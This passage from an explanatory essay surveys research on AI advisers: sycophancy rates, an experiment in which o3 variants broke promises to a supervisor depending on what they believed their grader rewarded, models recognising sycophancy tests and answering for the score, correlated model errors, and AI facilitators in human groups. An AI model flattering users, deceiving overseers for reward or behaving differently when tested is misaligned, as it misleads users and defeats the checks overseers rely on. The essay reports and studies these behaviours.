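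How sycophantic AI systems are also depends on what users ask about. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and used an automatic classifier to study those in which people wanted personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). After adding training on relationship guidance, Anthropic found half as much sycophancy on that subject in Claude Opus 4.7 as in its predecessor. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), which compared ten models, similarly found more sycophancy about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic of the ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most sycophantic.

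The 9 per cent and 64 per cent figures are not comparable, because the first comes from ordinary conversations and the second from deliberate attempts to tempt the model. Scores on a single test can also mislead. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticises a widely used benchmark for changing both the timing and the strength of the user's objection at once, so it is hard to tell which change affected the model's response. It also cites research in which phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed how sycophantic a model seemed.

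### No career, but a grader

AI systems can give in to pressure even though they have no career or friendships to protect. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the ordinary version gave up many correct answers when pressed by a user who had no power over it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* describes work by Philippe Laban and colleagues in which simply asking "are you sure?" changed a model's answer 46 per cent of the time, averaged over ten earlier models and seven tasks. The usual protections for human dissenters, such as anonymity and secure jobs, would not help with this.

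Training shapes an AI adviser's behaviour much as pay shapes a human adviser's. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (a person, another model or a computer program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model could learn to do the task well, or to work out what the grader rewards. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards good work.

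In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to test whether a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. They made two copies of a version of o3, an OpenAI model, and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then put each copy in a situation where it could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

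| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was highly honest or highly dishonest depending on what it had learned about the grader. Prendergast's theory predicts much the same of employees and their bosses. These versions came from a training run without safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 behaved. The rise during training is still worrying because companies are using more reinforcement learning.

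Good results on sycophancy tests are harder to interpret if models can recognise the tests. If a model disagrees with users because it has recognised a test that rewards disagreement, it may flatter them when it isn't being tested. Højmark and colleagues found examples of models identifying such tests and choosing the answer they expected to score well.

Like leaders, users of AI systems can keep their own view to themselves. They can also ask again with the opposite hint, which is nearly impossible with human advisers. One of the tests Yang and colleagues used contains 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair describing one quarrel from both sides. A model that tells both parties they did nothing wrong is acting as a yes-man. The director of the furniture company can't give the finance manager a different hint and get a fresh estimate, because the manager would remember the first conversation.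 With an AI system, the director can open a new conversation, switch off any memory of earlier ones and present the plan as a rival's.

Such checks matter partly because the user may not control the adviser's instructions. Naveed and Fain turned the same model into a fairly stubborn adviser or an extreme yes-man by changing a few paragraphs of its instructions. Companies that build products on a model usually write such instructions, and their customers seldom see them.

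### Many copies of one adviser

A principal can easily ask ten copies of a model for advice, but the copies are more likely than ten separate advisers to make the same mistakes. If three advisers are each wrong one time in five and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of them will be wrong only about one time in ten. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority will still be wrong one time in five, and the principal will be more confident after hearing the same advice three times. American analysts made a similar mistake when they gained confidence from repeated reports that all came from one source, Curveball.

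Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even if different companies had built them. Models trained on much the same text are a poor substitute for the rival departments that Alexander George wanted a president to hear.

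Letting AI models talk to one another can make their advice worse. In a 2025 study loosely based on Asch's experiments, Zhiyuan Weng, Guikun Chen and Wenguan Wang had a model answer reasoning questions after seeing other AI agents' answers. Every model they tested conformed to some extent. An AI agent has no embarrassment to avoid, so it may conform because it treats the others' answers as evidence, as some of Asch's subjects did. That is sensible if the other agents worked independently, but not if they are copies of the same model.

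Groups of AI agents are also bad at pooling the scattered facts of a hidden profile. Yuxuan Li, Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado tested 15 models on 65 such tasks. Groups chose correctly about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for a single agent with all the facts. The agents settled too early on what they all already knew and seldom tried to find out what the others had not shared.

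These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The remedy is also much simpler with AI advisers than with people, because the principal can give one model all the documents if nothing prevents it.

### AI facilitators and critics in human groups

An AI system might do more good by helping human advisers share what they know. Two large experiments tested this with hidden profiles and got different results.

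In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 five-person groups choose a city to host a sporting event. The best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2 when all the facts were counted, but the facts each member had made the runner-up look best. About 70 groups worked without help, and about 70 others saw one message encouraging members to share what they knew. The rest had a human or GPT-4o facilitator who tried to hear from everyone and tracked the pros and cons.

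The AI facilitator got the least active members to take part more, so groups shared more information, and people didn't seem to mind its presence. But neither the human nor the AI facilitator significantly affected which city the groups chose, apparently because important facts were still missing.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three choose among three candidates for a university post. In some groups, GPT-5 followed the discussion and stepped in when it judged it would help. It could summarise what people had said, prompt a quiet member or, if the group seemed to be agreeing too fast, play devil's advocate. It was not told which candidate was best.

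| Type of help | Groups | All three members chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 15 (33%) |
| AI messages to each member privately | 46 | 26 (57%) |
| AI messages to the whole group | 46 | 26 (57%) |

This is a big improvement, though the researchers' range of plausible effects runs from slight to very large. The result also doesn't clearly show what the AI system improved. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with AI help were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may have come from persuading a last hold-out rather than changing what the majority thought. Groups whose members got private messages did not share significantly more of the hidden facts about the best candidate, yet they did just as well as groups that got public messages.

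Córdova and colleagues found an effect where Alsobay and colleagues did not. They used a newer model, smaller groups, better-timed messages and a devil's advocate, and any of these could explain the different results. The tasks also differed. In the city task, everyone began with facts favouring the same wrong answer, which is the hardest kind of hidden profile for a group to solve.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of an AI critic. Han and Martelaro came closer in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), although they studied people working alone. They asked 45 design students to redesign a city's website for reporting problems such as potholes. Between drafts, some students reflected on their work, some read guidance on finding conflicts between the people affected, and some faced an AI agent that raised blunt objections on those people's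 behalf.

Students who used written guidance or an AI critic reconsidered more and made more improvements than those who only reflected. The AI critic raised more conflicting points of view than the written guidance did, and students who used it came up with more ideas and discarded more. But much of the benefit evidently came from having a structured list of things to question, which doesn't require an AI system.

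### Speaking for a junior member

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used an AI system to try to help people too junior to disagree openly. The researchers split 96 people into 24 groups of four and assigned three people in each group to be seniors and one to be a junior with a minority view. In one task, each group had to decide which candidate to promote to team leader.

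The experiment compared ordinary group discussion with two kinds of discussion assisted by an AI system. In the first, the AI system posted its own counterarguments to the group at regular intervals. In the second, the junior member could also send it a private message, which it reworded and posted as its own. The senior members couldn't tell which messages came from the junior member, or even that anyone in the group disagreed.

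The AI system's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and left people more satisfied. The private channel got juniors to contribute more, as intended, and protected them better than an ordinary suggestion box would have, but it also made them feel less psychologically safe and less satisfied. These results are tentative because the study included only 24 juniors. It also measured how people felt and took part, not whether the groups chose better candidates.

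One possible reason is that juniors had to watch the group discuss, or ignore, their own opinion as if a machine had thought of it. The design also gives up the advantage that real dissenters had in Nemeth's experiments, because listeners can't tell that the objection is sincere. Lee and colleagues mixed it with messages that a machine posted routinely, so the seniors had good reason to treat it as another exercise. Telling the seniors that a colleague meant it might have made them listen, but in a group of four they could then easily have guessed who disagreed.
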